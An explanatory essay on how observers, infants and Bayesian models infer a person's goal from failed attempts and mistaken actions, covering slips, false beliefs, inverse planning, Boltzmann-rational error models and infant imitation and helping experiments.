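# Inferring intended goals from failed attempts and mistaken actions

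## Why a failed act can mislead an observer about the goal

Goal inference is working out what someone is trying to bring about by watching what they do. A failed act can mislead an observer because its result may not be what the person intended. Suppose a man steps out of his house, shuts the front door behind him and finds himself locked out. An observer who inferred his goal from the result alone would conclude that he wanted to be locked out.

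That conclusion is probably wrong. The door may have slipped from his hand when he meant to hold it open, he may have believed the keys were in his pocket, or he may have gone out for a newspaper without thinking about how he would get back in. But the conclusion could be right if he is a tenant who is moving out and has left the keys on the kitchen table for the landlord. The observer may see exactly the same thing in all four cases, up to the moment the lock clicks.

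A goal is the state of affairs a person is trying to bring about, whether or not they succeed. The tenant's goal is to leave the keys behind a locked door, and he achieves it. The goal of the man who wanted a newspaper was to go out and come home again, but the observer saw a failed attempt, which is a sequence of actions aimed at a goal that it does not reach. To infer the goal from a failed attempt, the observer needs some idea of how people go wrong.

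### Where the error enters

When the door slips from the man's hand, his error is in execution. He knew where his keys were and had a sound plan, but his body did something else. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 such incidents and defined a slip as an action the person did not intend. Many of them are less clumsy than losing hold of a door. Norman describes setting out for the fish shop by a route almost identical to the drive home, missing the one turning that differs, and arriving home without fish. Anyone following the car would have thought Norman wanted to go home.

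The man who thinks the keys are in his pocket pulls the door shut on purpose, and his plan would work if he were right. His mistake is a false belief rather than a slip. Norman's article describes similar cases, including a person who reached up to take off a pair of glasses and found that they were not there. Norman classes these cases as slips, calling them "mode errors", but notes that the intention and the movement were both fine and that the person had misread the situation. For an observer trying to infer a goal, they fit better with false beliefs, because the action makes sense once the observer knows what the person believed.

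A man may also lock himself out because he never thought about getting back in. He need not believe anything false. If someone had stopped him on the threshold and asked where his keys were, he would have said they were on the kitchen table and gone to fetch them. His mistake was to stop planning too early. This is common because, as *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) points out, nobody can plan ahead for everything, and people get by on partial plans. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses being locked out of the house as its example of how this habit can go wrong. Planning a few steps, carrying them out and then planning again saves a lot of effort, but it goes badly when one of those steps cannot be undone.

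Sometimes a person also briefly confuses the goal itself with a similar one. Alanqary and colleagues studied this with an animated figure that stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five English words. In one animation, the figure means to spell "pear" but builds "paer", and only later corrects it. Its movements are accurate, and its plan is a good one for building "paer". Norman's "description errors" are similar. For example, someone means to put the lid back on the sugar bowl but puts it on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size.

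A failed attempt at a goal is different from a change of goal. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards a single destination, she may have decided to go somewhere else, or she may have just posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand. If she has decided to go somewhere else, she is pursuing a new goal and has not failed, whereas the figure that builds "paer" was trying to build "pear" the whole time.

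Safety researchers use a coarser distinction. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason (2008) classifies errors by whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip or a lapse of memory. If they did but the plan still failed to reach its goal, the error is a mistake, a category that includes errors caused by false beliefs and by short-sighted plans. In Reason's medical examples, one physician writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5, another uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease, and a junior doctor makes no adjustment at all, not knowing that kidney disease requires one. All three prescriptions are wrong, but all three doctors presumably wanted the patient to have the right dose.

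Reason also argues that errors take recurrent and predictable forms, and that different situations produce different ones. An observer can therefore learn which errors to expect in each situation.

What the person does next often helps as well. Alanqary and colleagues describe someone who leaves the house without their keys and turns back. If they turn back after one step, an observer might attribute this to a mistaken action, such as stepping further than intended, but if they first reach the bus stop, a failure to think ahead is the better guess. In the locked-door example, a man who lunges for the handle as the door swings shut probably never meant to let go of it, whereas one who walks away and pats his pockets when he returns an hour later probably thought he had his keys.

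People can infer the right goal without diagnosing the error. In the block-stacking experiment, observers favoured "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the tower, even though the letters were in the wrong order. When Alanqary and colleagues asked participants whether they had just seen a mistake, 70% noticed one when it was there, but participants correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even 18-month-old infants offer help to adults whose plans have failed.

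### States, rewards, policies and planners

Researchers who model this kind of reasoning use a few terms, mostly from the mathematics of decision-making. A state is everything that matters about the situation at one moment, such as where the man is standing, whether the door is shut and where the keys are. An action is something he can do in that state, such as pulling the door or picking up the keys. It leads to a new state, which sometimes depends partly on chance. In Baker and colleagues' example of golf, the state is the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot, and nobody can be sure exactly where the ball will end up.

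A reward function is a rule that gives each state or outcome a number for how much the person wants it. For the man who went out for a newspaper, being back indoors might get a 1 and being locked out a 0. A goal is the simplest case, with one number for every state that counts as success and a lower one for everything else. Reward functions can also express finer trade-offs, as when a golfer loses one point for each stroke and tries to lose as few as possible.

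A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey covering economics and machine learning, warn that economists normally use the word for taxes and regulations. Here it only describes how someone behaves. An observer could write down a man's policy at his front door ("takes the keys on 199 mornings out of 200") without having any view about what he wants.

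The planner is the process, good or bad, that turns a person's reward function and beliefs into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat it as a mathematical function that maps a reward function to a policy and contains all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias. Their definition also includes false beliefs in the planner, but it is often more useful to keep beliefs separate, since an observer may know what a person could and could not see.

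An observer can see behaviour but not the reward function or the planner behind it, and different combinations of the two can produce the same act. A careful planner with the tenant's reward function shuts the door with the keys inside because the tenant wants to leave them there. A forgetful planner can do the same thing by mistake, with the reward function of a man who wants to get back in.

### Bayes' rule for goals

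Baker and colleagues call the way back from actions to goals inverse planning: the observer takes a model of how people plan and runs it in reverse. They compare it with vision, where the brain starts from an image and works back to the scene that produced it. The tool for running the model in reverse is Bayes' rule, a standard result of probability theory:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

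The left side is the probability of a goal given the actions, which is what the observer wants to know. The prior, P(goal), is how probable the goal was before the person acted. The likelihood, P(actions | goal), is how probable those actions would be if the person had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the product for every candidate goal and then scales the results to add up to one. Baker and colleagues also make every term depend on the environment, since walls and doors limit what anyone can do.

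The prior comes from general knowledge about what people tend to want, and it also determines which goals the observer considers. Estimating the likelihood, the probability of an action given a goal, requires a model of how people with that goal act, including the errors they make.

An observer who assumes that people never err can become certain of the wrong goal. Suppose that of every 1,000 people who walk out of a front door, one wants to leave the keys locked inside and 999 want to come back in. The observer sees a man shut the door with the keys on the table, and must give this action a likelihood of zero for anyone who wants to come back in. Zero times 999 in 1,000 is still zero, so the observer becomes certain that the man wanted to be locked out, and no amount of prior knowledge can correct the error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found a version of this problem in earlier computer methods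 for recognising plans. Those methods assume that a person can always still reach their goal, so they cannot identify the likely goal after an irreversible failure.

If the observer's model allows for errors, the likelihood of a lockout for someone who wants to come back is no longer zero. Suppose it is 5 in 1,000 trips, with one caused by the door slipping, one by a false belief about the keys and three by a failure to think ahead. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.999 × 0.005, or about 0.005, for the goal of coming back, and 0.001 × 1, or 0.001, for the goal of leaving the keys inside. After scaling these to sum to 1, the observer is about 83% sure that the man wants to get back in. If he then rattles the handle, the figure rises above 99%, assuming that nine in ten people who want to get back in would do so, but only one in a hundred tenants who meant to leave their keys inside.

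Adding up the separate routes to the same action is a small instance of a general formula. Armstrong and Mindermann write the probability of a policy, given a reward function, as a sum over all the planners a person might have, each weighted by its probability. They point out that the sum is undefined without those weights. The one, the one and the three in the example are weights of this kind, and an observer could not have learned them by watching the man at his door on a single morning.

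A model that leaves out a type of error can also infer the wrong goal in less extreme cases. When Alanqary and colleagues ran a model that did not allow for confused goals on the "paer" animation, it gave "reap" a higher probability than "pear" because "reap" takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Human observers did not make this mistake.

The same scheme can include beliefs. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a standard method in which the probability of an action depends on both the person's goal and their belief, and the observer infers the two jointly. The observer would then compare pairs such as "the man wants to get back in and thinks he has his keys" and "the man wants to get back in and knows he doesn't have them."

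### Machines that learn from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning version of the task, estimates a reward function from behaviour. In the largest published real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of, engineers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety, scenery and the like. Some of those trips presumably included wrong turnings, which would not reflect the travellers' preferences.

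One of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's three principles for building AI is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. Russell restates this principle from the 2019 book *Human Compatible* in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A machine that follows it without a model of human error will mistake people's errors for their wishes. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) gives the example of a machine that watches someone lose at chess and decides that they preferred to lose. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, expect the problem to become more pressing as AI assistants become more personal, because an assistant will have to infer what its user wants in tasks that the user is still learning to do.

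## How infants respond to failed attempts

Infants have seen far less failure than adults have, and they cannot yet answer questions about what somebody was trying to do. Developmental psychologists therefore test them by having an adult fail at something in front of an infant and then giving the infant the same objects. An infant who goes only by what they saw will copy the failure, but one who has worked out the goal may complete the act, even though nobody has ever shown them the completed version.

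### The dumbbell and the missed button

*Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995) introduced this method with five home-made objects that no child could have played with before. The first was a small dumbbell made of two wooden cubes, each with a plastic tube attached. One tube fitted so tightly inside the other that separating them took a hard pull. The second was a box with a recessed button that set off a buzzer, and a wooden stick for pressing it. The other three were a loop to hang on a prong, a string of beads to lower into a cylinder, and a plastic square with a hole that fitted over a peg.

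Forty children aged 18 months took part, in four groups of ten. Each child sat on a parent's lap, watched an adult handle an object for about 20 seconds, and then had 20 seconds to play with it. One group saw the adult perform each act successfully three times. Another group saw him fail three times. He gripped the dumbbell by its cubes and pulled, but one hand slipped off the end. He brought the stick down to the left of the button, then to the right of it, then above it, and the buzzer never sounded. He gave no sign of disappointment in his words or his face, so the children had only his movements to go on. (He was acting, of course. His real goal was to look like someone trying to press a button.)

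The other two groups were controls. Ten children got the objects with no demonstration. If they had pulled the dumbbell apart as often as the others, the toy alone would have been enough to prompt the act. Another ten watched the adult handle each object for just as long but with no apparent purpose. For example, he pressed the ends of the dumbbell inwards and slid the stick back and forth across the box. This group served to test whether children do more with a toy once an adult has touched it.

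Children who had seen only failures completed an average of 4.00 of the five acts. Those who had seen the acts done properly averaged 3.80, a difference that chance could easily explain. Children averaged 1.20 without a demonstration and 1.00 after the purposeless handling.

The children did not need practice either. Eight of the ten who saw failed attempts completed the act with the first object, as did eight of the ten who saw it succeed, compared with five of the 20 controls. Those who saw failed attempts took only about five seconds to complete the act after touching the object, compared with four for children who had seen it done. The plastic square was the only object they had much trouble with. Children who had seen it fitted over the peg had just as much trouble, so the cause was probably that 18-month-olds are clumsy.

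Meltzoff thinks it unlikely that the children were trying to copy the failures and completed the intended action by accident, since it is easier to miss a peg than to fit a hole over it. When a child's own hands slipped off the dumbbell, the child pulled harder and stopped only when it came apart. The children were also able to copy pointless movements. Nine of the ten who had watched the purposeless handling reproduced at least one of its movements, which hardly any of the other children made.

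A second experiment used only the dumbbell. Thirty children watched a woman try to pull it apart and lose her grip. Another 30 watched a device with two mechanical arms make the same movements. Its pincers held the cubes, moved outwards and slid off the end. Meltzoff wanted to know whether the path of the movement was enough to suggest the goal. Apparently it was not, because 60% of the children pulled the dumbbell apart after watching the woman and only 10% after watching the machine. Both groups watched almost without looking away, and neither display upset them.

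Meltzoff has since developed the idea that infants understand other people by seeing them as "like me". According to Meltzoff and Williamson's *The Importance of Imitation for Theories of Social-Cognitive Development* (2010), infants know from their own experience what it is to want something and reach for it, and they assume the same of anyone who acts as they do. Every observer needs a model of how people act. On this view, infants get theirs from their own experience, and it does not fit a pair of pincers.

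The machine experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Meltzoff and Williamson also report an experiment by Slaughter and Corbett (2007) in which 12- and 18-month-olds copied less from mechanical pincers, and even from hands in mittens, than from bare hands, although the pincers succeeded. Infants may therefore ignore a failing machine because they are slow to copy any machine, whether or not they see a goal in its movements. The machine may even have discouraged them, since fewer children pulled the dumbbell apart after seeing it (three of 30) than in Meltzoff's original control groups (six of 20). Johnson, Booth and O'Hearn (2001) also found that infants will sometimes imitate a puppet, so the distinction between people and everything else is not firm.

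Meltzoff distinguished the end state of a physical movement, the goal of an act, and an intention in somebody's mind. He thought the children must have understood more than the end state, but that the experiments could not show whether they had understood the adult's intention as well as the goal. A child does not need to think about the adult's mind to infer that the goal of the tugging is to pull the dumbbell apart.

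### Reading goals or learning about objects

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, doubted that the children needed to think about the adult's goal. Objects have visible uses, which psychologists call affordances. A cylinder, for example, is the right shape for putting things in. In Meltzoff's failed attempts, the beads crossed the rim of the cylinder before they fell outside it, while in the purposeless handling they came down on the table 10 centimetres away. Only the failed attempts, then, showed children which parts of the objects go together. A child might learn from this that beads go in cylinders without learning anything about what the adult wanted.

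To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment in London with copies of Meltzoff's objects and added two conditions. In the first, called emulation learning, the infant saw the object for ten seconds before a cardboard screen went up. The experimenter performed the act behind the screen, lowered it to show the result, raised it again to put everything back, and gave the object to the infant. These infants saw the result (or, with the box, only heard the buzzer) but never saw anyone try to produce it. In the second condition, the experimenter held the two relevant parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds, for instance with the loop in front of the prong, and then put them down. The dumbbell had no second part to bring close, so he just held it still.

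Each experiment had 40 infants in groups of ten. The percentages below are the share of trials in which infants completed the act within 20 seconds.

| What the infants saw | Meltzoff, 18 months | Huang and colleagues, 19 months | Huang and colleagues, 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The completed act | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| Three failed attempts | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| The result, with the action hidden | not tested | 48% | 39% |
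| The parts held close together | not tested | not tested | 48% |
| Purposeless handling | 20% | 25% | not tested |
| No demonstration | 24% | not tested | not tested |

Infants who saw failed attempts did not do significantly better than infants in either of the new conditions. Huang and colleagues also recorded the first thing each infant did with each object. Among the 19-month-olds, the first action was the target act in 60% of trials after a full demonstration, but only 32% after failed attempts, 26% when a screen had hidden the action and 12% after purposeless handling. The 17-month-olds showed a similar pattern, with 62% after a full demonstration and between 16% and 28% in the other conditions. The researchers questioned why infants who had worked out what the adult meant to do would not do it straight away. Many seemed to have explored the objects first and discovered the act for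 themselves.

This is a good objection. The experiments show that infants can arrive at the act by learning about objects, but they don't establish that the infants who watched failed attempts did so. The infants in the screen condition saw the beads lying in the cylinder, which the failed attempts never showed, so the two groups may have reached similar scores from different information.

The groups were also very small, and scores varied widely between infants. An experiment of this size would miss a real 20-percentage-point difference in completion rate between failed attempts and the screen condition more often than not. Among the 19-month-olds, failed attempts led to significantly more completed acts than purposeless handling did, but the screen condition did not differ significantly from purposeless handling in this way. The experiment with 17-month-olds had no purposeless handling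 condition, and the overall differences between its groups fell just short of significance.

Infants who infer goals would also do well in the condition where the parts are held close together, because an adult who holds a loop in front of a prong for ten seconds looks rather like someone about to hang it up. Huang and colleagues recognized part of this problem and showed each arrangement only once, in case repetition made it look like a series of failed attempts.

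The first actions are harder to explain away, though infants who see a full demonstration learn the method as well as the goal. An infant who knows that the loop belongs on the prong may still fumble with it first if nobody has shown them how to put it there.

In *Re-enacting intended acts*, Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999) had already found that 18-month-olds completed 72% of the acts after seeing failed attempts, close to Meltzoff's figure. Infants who saw only the end result reproduced it less often than those who saw the whole action, which was some evidence against learning from objects alone. Huang and colleagues replied that the end-result group had never seen the objects in their starting state, so they could not tell what had changed. In their own study, infants completed fewer acts after failed attempts than in either earlier study. Huang and colleagues suggested that this was because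 their stricter scoring put near misses in a separate category, but they could not rule out small differences in how they acted out the failures.

Meltzoff and Williamson restated the original interpretation eight years later without directly answering these results. They again relied on the machine, which moved the dumbbell much as the woman did, but infants who watched it rarely completed the act. This is fair evidence against an explanation based only on how objects move, but it comes from only one of the five toys, and infants' reluctance to copy pincers weakens it.

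Bayes' rule suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. If a loop lies next to a prong, a sensible observer would assign a higher prior probability, before anyone moves, to someone wanting to hang the loop on the prong. Three near misses then raise that probability further, because a person with that goal might well miss narrowly, while a person without it would rarely come so close three times. An infant who infers goals should therefore pay attention to what objects are for.

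Researchers still disagree about whether the infant attributes the goal to the adult. Imitation is a poor test of this, because an infant will hang up the loop whether it thinks "he wants the loop on the prong" or "loops go on prongs."

### Accidents and constraints

A better test keeps the object the same and changes the adult's apparent reasons. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) did this by comparing deliberate actions with accidents. As Meltzoff and Williamson describe the experiment, 18-month-olds were more likely to imitate an action if the adult seemed to do it deliberately and said "There!" than if the adult seemed to do it by accident and said "Woops!" The object's visible uses alone cannot easily explain this difference. But the words allow a simpler explanation than inferring goals, since children of that age may have learned that whatever comes before "Woops!" is not worth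 repeating.

*Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) varied whether an adult's hands were free. The 14-month-olds watched her switch on a light box by bending over and pressing it with her forehead. For some infants, her hands lay free on the table, and for others, they held a blanket around her shoulders. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her hands free used their own heads to switch on the light, compared with 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied. Most of the infants who didn't use their heads used their hands.

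The usual interpretation is that the infants, in effect, worked out why she had used her head. If her hands were busy, she had no choice, and her goal was probably just to turn on the light, but if they were free, she must have had some reason for using her head, so perhaps that was part of her goal. Understanding a failed attempt takes the same kind of inference, because the observer has to separate what the person wanted from what the circumstances forced on them.

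Schwier and colleagues ran a similar test with 32 infants aged 12 months. An adult made a toy dog walk up to a toy house, pause at the door, back away and jump in through the chimney. The door was shut for half the infants and wide open for the other half. It was always open when the infants took their turn. Over two trials, 81% of those who had seen the demonstration with the door open put the dog down the chimney at least once, compared with 44% of those who had seen it with the door shut.

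The researchers concluded that even 12-month-olds understand something about why people choose one way of doing things over another. I would not put much weight on the first trial alone.

The two groups did not differ significantly on that trial, and almost all of the gap between them came from the second trial. Most infants in both groups also used the door at some point, and those who used both routes in the same trial always tried the door first.

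*Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012) reproduced the head-touch result but challenged its interpretation. Ten of 14 infants used their heads when the adult's hands had been free, compared with four of 14 when her hands had been occupied. The researchers suspected that the strange sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket distracts infants from what she does with her head, so they let another group get used to her occupied hands beforehand. Infants who reason about constraints should still have used their own hands, because hers were no freer than before, but 11 of 15 used their heads. When the researchers added a distraction to the version with free hands, eight of 15 infants used their heads, a proportion between those of the first two groups.

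*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017) found no effect of constraining the adult's hands. Ten of 20 infants used their heads after seeing the adult with her hands covered, and four of ten did so after seeing them uncovered. These groups are too small to rule out a modest effect, but a gap as wide as the original 69% to 21% should have been at least partly visible.

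Paulus, Hunnius and colleagues (2011), including Bekkering, who had also worked on the original experiment, proposed instead that infants copy an action when they can match the adult's posture and the action produces an interesting effect. An infant can lean on the table with both hands, as the adult did when her hands were free, but has no blanket to hold. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that other explanations also fit those results.

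The rational interpretation does not imply that infants are thinking about minds. *What's Special about Human Imitation* describes infants in these experiments as guided by things they cannot observe, which might be intentions, physical causes or both. An infant could understand that busy hands cannot press a switch and still not consider what the woman had in mind.

### Infants of a year and younger

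Bellagamba and Tomasello also tested 12-month-olds, who seldom completed the acts after watching failed attempts. Schwier and colleagues argue that 12-month-olds may still have some idea of goals. To succeed, an infant has to imagine a result that never happened and then produce it, and either step might be too hard at that age. Meltzoff had suggested that infants come to understand goals in stages, first for simple body movements, then for actions on objects, and then for the use of one object as a tool on another. Infants' understanding of tools changes sharply at around 15 to 18 months, so a younger infant might watch the stick miss the button and see only an arm moving.

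Twelve-month-olds infer goals better when they don't have to imagine the outcome. In *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals* (2005), Carpenter, Call and Tomasello had an adult make a toy hop along with sound effects, using the same movement whether or not there was a house for the toy to end up in. When there was a house, infants tended not to copy the hopping. When there was no house, they copied both the hopping and the noises, presumably because the hopping itself then seemed to be the goal.

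Twelve-month-olds can also learn from a failed attempt which method to use. Nielsen (2006), in *Copying Actions and Copying Outcomes*, showed 204 children aged 12, 18 and 24 months how to open a series of boxes. The youngest copied the adult's method only if they had a logical reason to. According to Meltzoff and Williamson, one such reason was that the adult had first tried without a tool and failed, which suggested that the tool was necessary. Older children did not always need such a reason. The 18-month-olds were as likely to copy the adult's actions as the outcome if the adult was friendly, but copied the outcome if the adult was aloof. Copying therefore depends partly on how children feel about the person, which is another reason to be cautious about using it to measure goal inference.

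Other methods require less manual skill. Hamlin, Hallinan and Woodward (2008) had infants watch an adult strain to reach one of two toys. When the infants could then choose a toy, they tended to pick the one she had been reaching for. Meltzoff and Williamson point out that this task is easier than the dumbbell task because the goal is visible. Skerry and Spelke (2014) measured how long infants looked at an agent's emotional reaction, since infants look longer at things they do not expect. Infants in their first year looked longer at a negative reaction if the agent had just reached its goal than if it had failed, so they seem to have known that failure is disappointing. But Skerry and Spelke had first shown the infants what the goal was, so the infants only had to recognise the failure, not infer the goal from it.

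### Helping someone who has failed

Helping studies avoid one weakness of imitation studies, because the infant has to respond to another person's goal instead of adopting it. Warneken and Tomasello (2006) found that 18-month-olds picked up things an adult accidentally dropped and opened cabinet doors for an adult who could not open them. They did not do these things when the adult needed no help. An infant who had only learned that cabinet doors open would have had no reason to treat the two situations differently.

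Younger infants help less reliably, and whether they help seems to depend on how much they have to infer. At 14 months, they can help an adult whose goal is obvious from his current action, such as reaching for something. They do not reliably help an adult who has been stacking books when one falls off the pile. Someone might do many things with a fallen book, and only the earlier stacking shows that the adult wants it back on top.

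Like human children, at least one chimpanzee could recognise what would solve someone else's problem. Meltzoff cites an experiment by Premack and Woodruff (1978), in which a language-trained chimpanzee saw an actor facing a problem and correctly chose which of two pictures showed the solution. This is closer to helping than to imitation, since the chimpanzee did not have to perform the act. The result comes from a single animal with unusual training.

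Some researchers have studied how infants judge helpers instead of whether infants help. In the main experiment of *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023), 8- and 15-month-olds watched someone try and fail to open a box with a toy inside while two potential helpers looked on. The toys then changed places, and the helpers opened different boxes. This separated what the person was trying to do, open a particular box, from what the person presumably wanted, the toy. Infants and toddlers evaluated the two helpers differently, and Woo connects this pattern to their developing understanding of means and ends.

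Infants' apparent preference for helpers is unreliable evidence of how they understand failed attempts, however. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a replication across many laboratories, used a well-known test in which a character struggles to climb a hill. It found evidence against infants preferring a character who helps the climber to one who gets in the way. If the preference exists, it is weaker or develops later than earlier studies suggested.

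Infants might still understand the climber's goal but not care who helps. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) found that 12-month-olds looked longer when a character took an unnecessary detour to an object, as expected if they understood that the character wanted to reach it. But it found no evidence that they understood helping as making things better for that character.

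Related findings have also been hard to repeat. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) tested 160 two-year-olds and found no evidence that they looked ahead to where a person was about to act. FORRT's replication atlas lists one attempt to repeat *Eighteen- and 24-month-old infants correct others in anticipation of action mistakes*, with mixed results.

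The failed-attempt result has held up better at 18 months. Bellagamba and Tomasello reproduced it at that age, Johnson and colleagues found it at 15 months, and the 19-month-olds tested by Huang and colleagues completed about twice as many acts after failed attempts as after purposeless handling. Researchers disagree much more about why infants complete the act than about whether they do. The studies are small, however, and the effect may turn out to be smaller in samples of hundreds.

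The right way to help someone depends on why they failed, so knowing what they wanted is not always enough. *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping* cites work by Gweon and Schulz (2011) showing that infants who cannot yet talk can infer the cause of their own failures from other people's successes and failures. If a toy always works for one person and never for another, the problem is probably the person, whereas a toy that works only some of the time for everybody is probably faulty.

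The same article describes an experiment by Bridgers and colleagues with two- and three-year-olds. The children learned about three toys, each with a yellow button that played music and a red button that did nothing, except that on one toy the yellow button was broken. An adult who knew none of this then pressed a button, heard no music and asked for help. She needed to be shown the yellow button if she had pressed the red one, and needed a different toy if she had pressed the broken yellow one. Her goal and the result were the same in both cases, but the article reports that even toddlers readily used what they knew about the causes to decide how to help.

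This failure differs from the ones Meltzoff acted out. His adult knew where the button was but missed it, whereas the adult with the musical toys pressed the button she meant to press but was wrong, or at least ignorant, about what it would do. The experiments with 18-month-olds show that they can infer an adult's goal when her hand slips. The children who inferred the goal when the adult was mistaken about a toy were two and three years old, and they had the advantage of knowing how the toy worked.

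## Treating errors as random slips

The simplest mathematical model of error treats every mistake like a hand slipping off a dumbbell, which has very little to do with what the person wants. It assumes that people know which action would best serve their goal and usually take it, but sometimes take a worse one by chance. Researchers call such people Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used the model's formula to describe the energies of molecules in a gas.

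### From values to probabilities

An observer who uses this model picks a candidate goal and works out how good each available action would be for someone who had it. The value of an action, written Q, includes what is likely to follow, so a step towards a door is good because it shortens the rest of the walk. The observer then converts the values into probabilities:

P(action a | state s, goal g) = exp(β × Q(s, a, g)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × Q(s, b, g)) over every available action b

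Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks good actions. *Limited or Biased* (2022), a paper on simulating investors, illustrates this with a choice between three actions. All three are equally likely when β is 0, whatever they are worth, but only the best one is likely when β is 10.

For each candidate goal, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the person's actions under that goal, then combines the product with the goal's prior using Bayes' rule.

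Suppose a woman is standing in a corridor with an exit at each end, and the observer thinks she is equally likely to want either one. Let a step towards her exit be worth one unit more than a step away from it, and let β be 2. She is then exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely to step towards her exit as away from it, so she goes the right way 88% of the time. She takes three steps to the right and one to the left. Each step to the right multiplies the odds that she wants the right-hand exit by 7.4, and the step to the left divides them by 7.4. The odds are then exp(4), or about 55 to 1, so the observer is 98% sure that she wants the right-hand exit.

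Without the wrong step, the odds would have been about 400 to 1, but 55 to 1 is still high enough for a confident answer. An observer who allowed for no errors would have to rule out both exits. β determines how much each step counts. With a β of 0.5, the same four steps give odds of only 2.7 to 1.

### Aliens in mazes

Baker and colleagues tested whether this kind of calculation predicts how people infer goals. Participants read that a dot was an intelligent alien on its way to a goal, then watched it move across a grid of 17 by 9 squares. The letters A, B and C marked the possible goals. A wall, sometimes with a gap, extended up from the bottom edge. The models penalized each straight step by one unit and each diagonal step by √2, so a sensible alien would take the shortest path. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

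The gap in the wall affected participants' answers even when the alien did not use it. If the wall was solid, an alien going around it might have been heading for A or B. If a gap offered a short cut to B, participants who saw the alien go around the wall anyway thought B less likely.

Baker and colleagues compared three models that all used the Boltzmann rule but allowed for different kinds of goal. In the fixed-goal model, the alien has one destination. In the changing-goal model, it may switch to another after any step. In the subgoal model, it may have somewhere to visit on the way. They also included a rule of thumb based only on the alien's latest step, which takes the goal to be whatever the alien has just moved towards.

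In the first of three tasks, 16 people judged the alien's goal as it moved. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete journeys by the same alien and predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average human judgement, where 1 is a perfect match.

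| Model | Judging the goal during the journey | Judging an earlier goal afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal model did worst because it can explain a detour only as noise. It fit the judgements people made during the journey best with a β of 0.5, compared with 2 for the changing-goal model. This low value treats the aliens as so erratic that a single step was only weak evidence of their goal. When an alien went around a wall with a gap in it and then turned sharply towards B, participants quickly decided that it now wanted B, while the fixed-goal model still rated A more likely because of all the earlier steps.

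The rule of thumb came close to the best model in the first task, and most of the difference came from a small set of cases. In these cases the latest steps fitted A and B equally well, but the alien had earlier ignored the gap. People remembered this and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the rule of thumb gave them about the same probability.

These strong correlations support the idea that people compare what they see with what a sensible agent would do. They are much weaker evidence about how people understand errors, because Baker and colleagues chose each alien's destination and route, so even the strangest detours were deliberate. The researchers also caution that their results may not extend beyond simple mazes.

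In the route-prediction task, an observer can explain any path by adding enough subgoals. Bayes' rule limits this because a more complicated goal has a lower prior, so the observer should infer one only if it explains a detour that would otherwise be a coincidence. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who regularly goes a few blocks out of their way at the same place on the way home from work, probably to stop for groceries. But a driver might also miss the same turning every evening, and an observer who treats errors as independent accidents will conclude that the detour is intentional.

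### Bayesian models of imitation

Several researchers have used Bayes' rule to build machines that learn from people roughly as infants seem to. Verma and Rao, in *Goal-Based Imitation as Probabilistic Inference over Graphical Models*, treated imitation as inferring a goal and then choosing actions to reach it. Rao, Shon and Meltzoff (2007), in *A Bayesian model of imitation in infants and robots*, tried to describe infants and robots with one such framework.

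They started from a theory that imitation develops in four stages. Infants first move their bodies at random and learn what happens, which the theory calls "body babbling". They then copy body movements, later copy actions on objects, and finally infer what other people intend. The equivalent of babbling for a machine is to try out actions and count the results. This gives it a forward model, which is the probability of each next state given the current state and the action. The machine can then infer a goal from a single observed step:

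P(goal | state, action, next state) ∝ P(next state | state, action) × P(action | state, goal) × P(state | goal) × P(goal)

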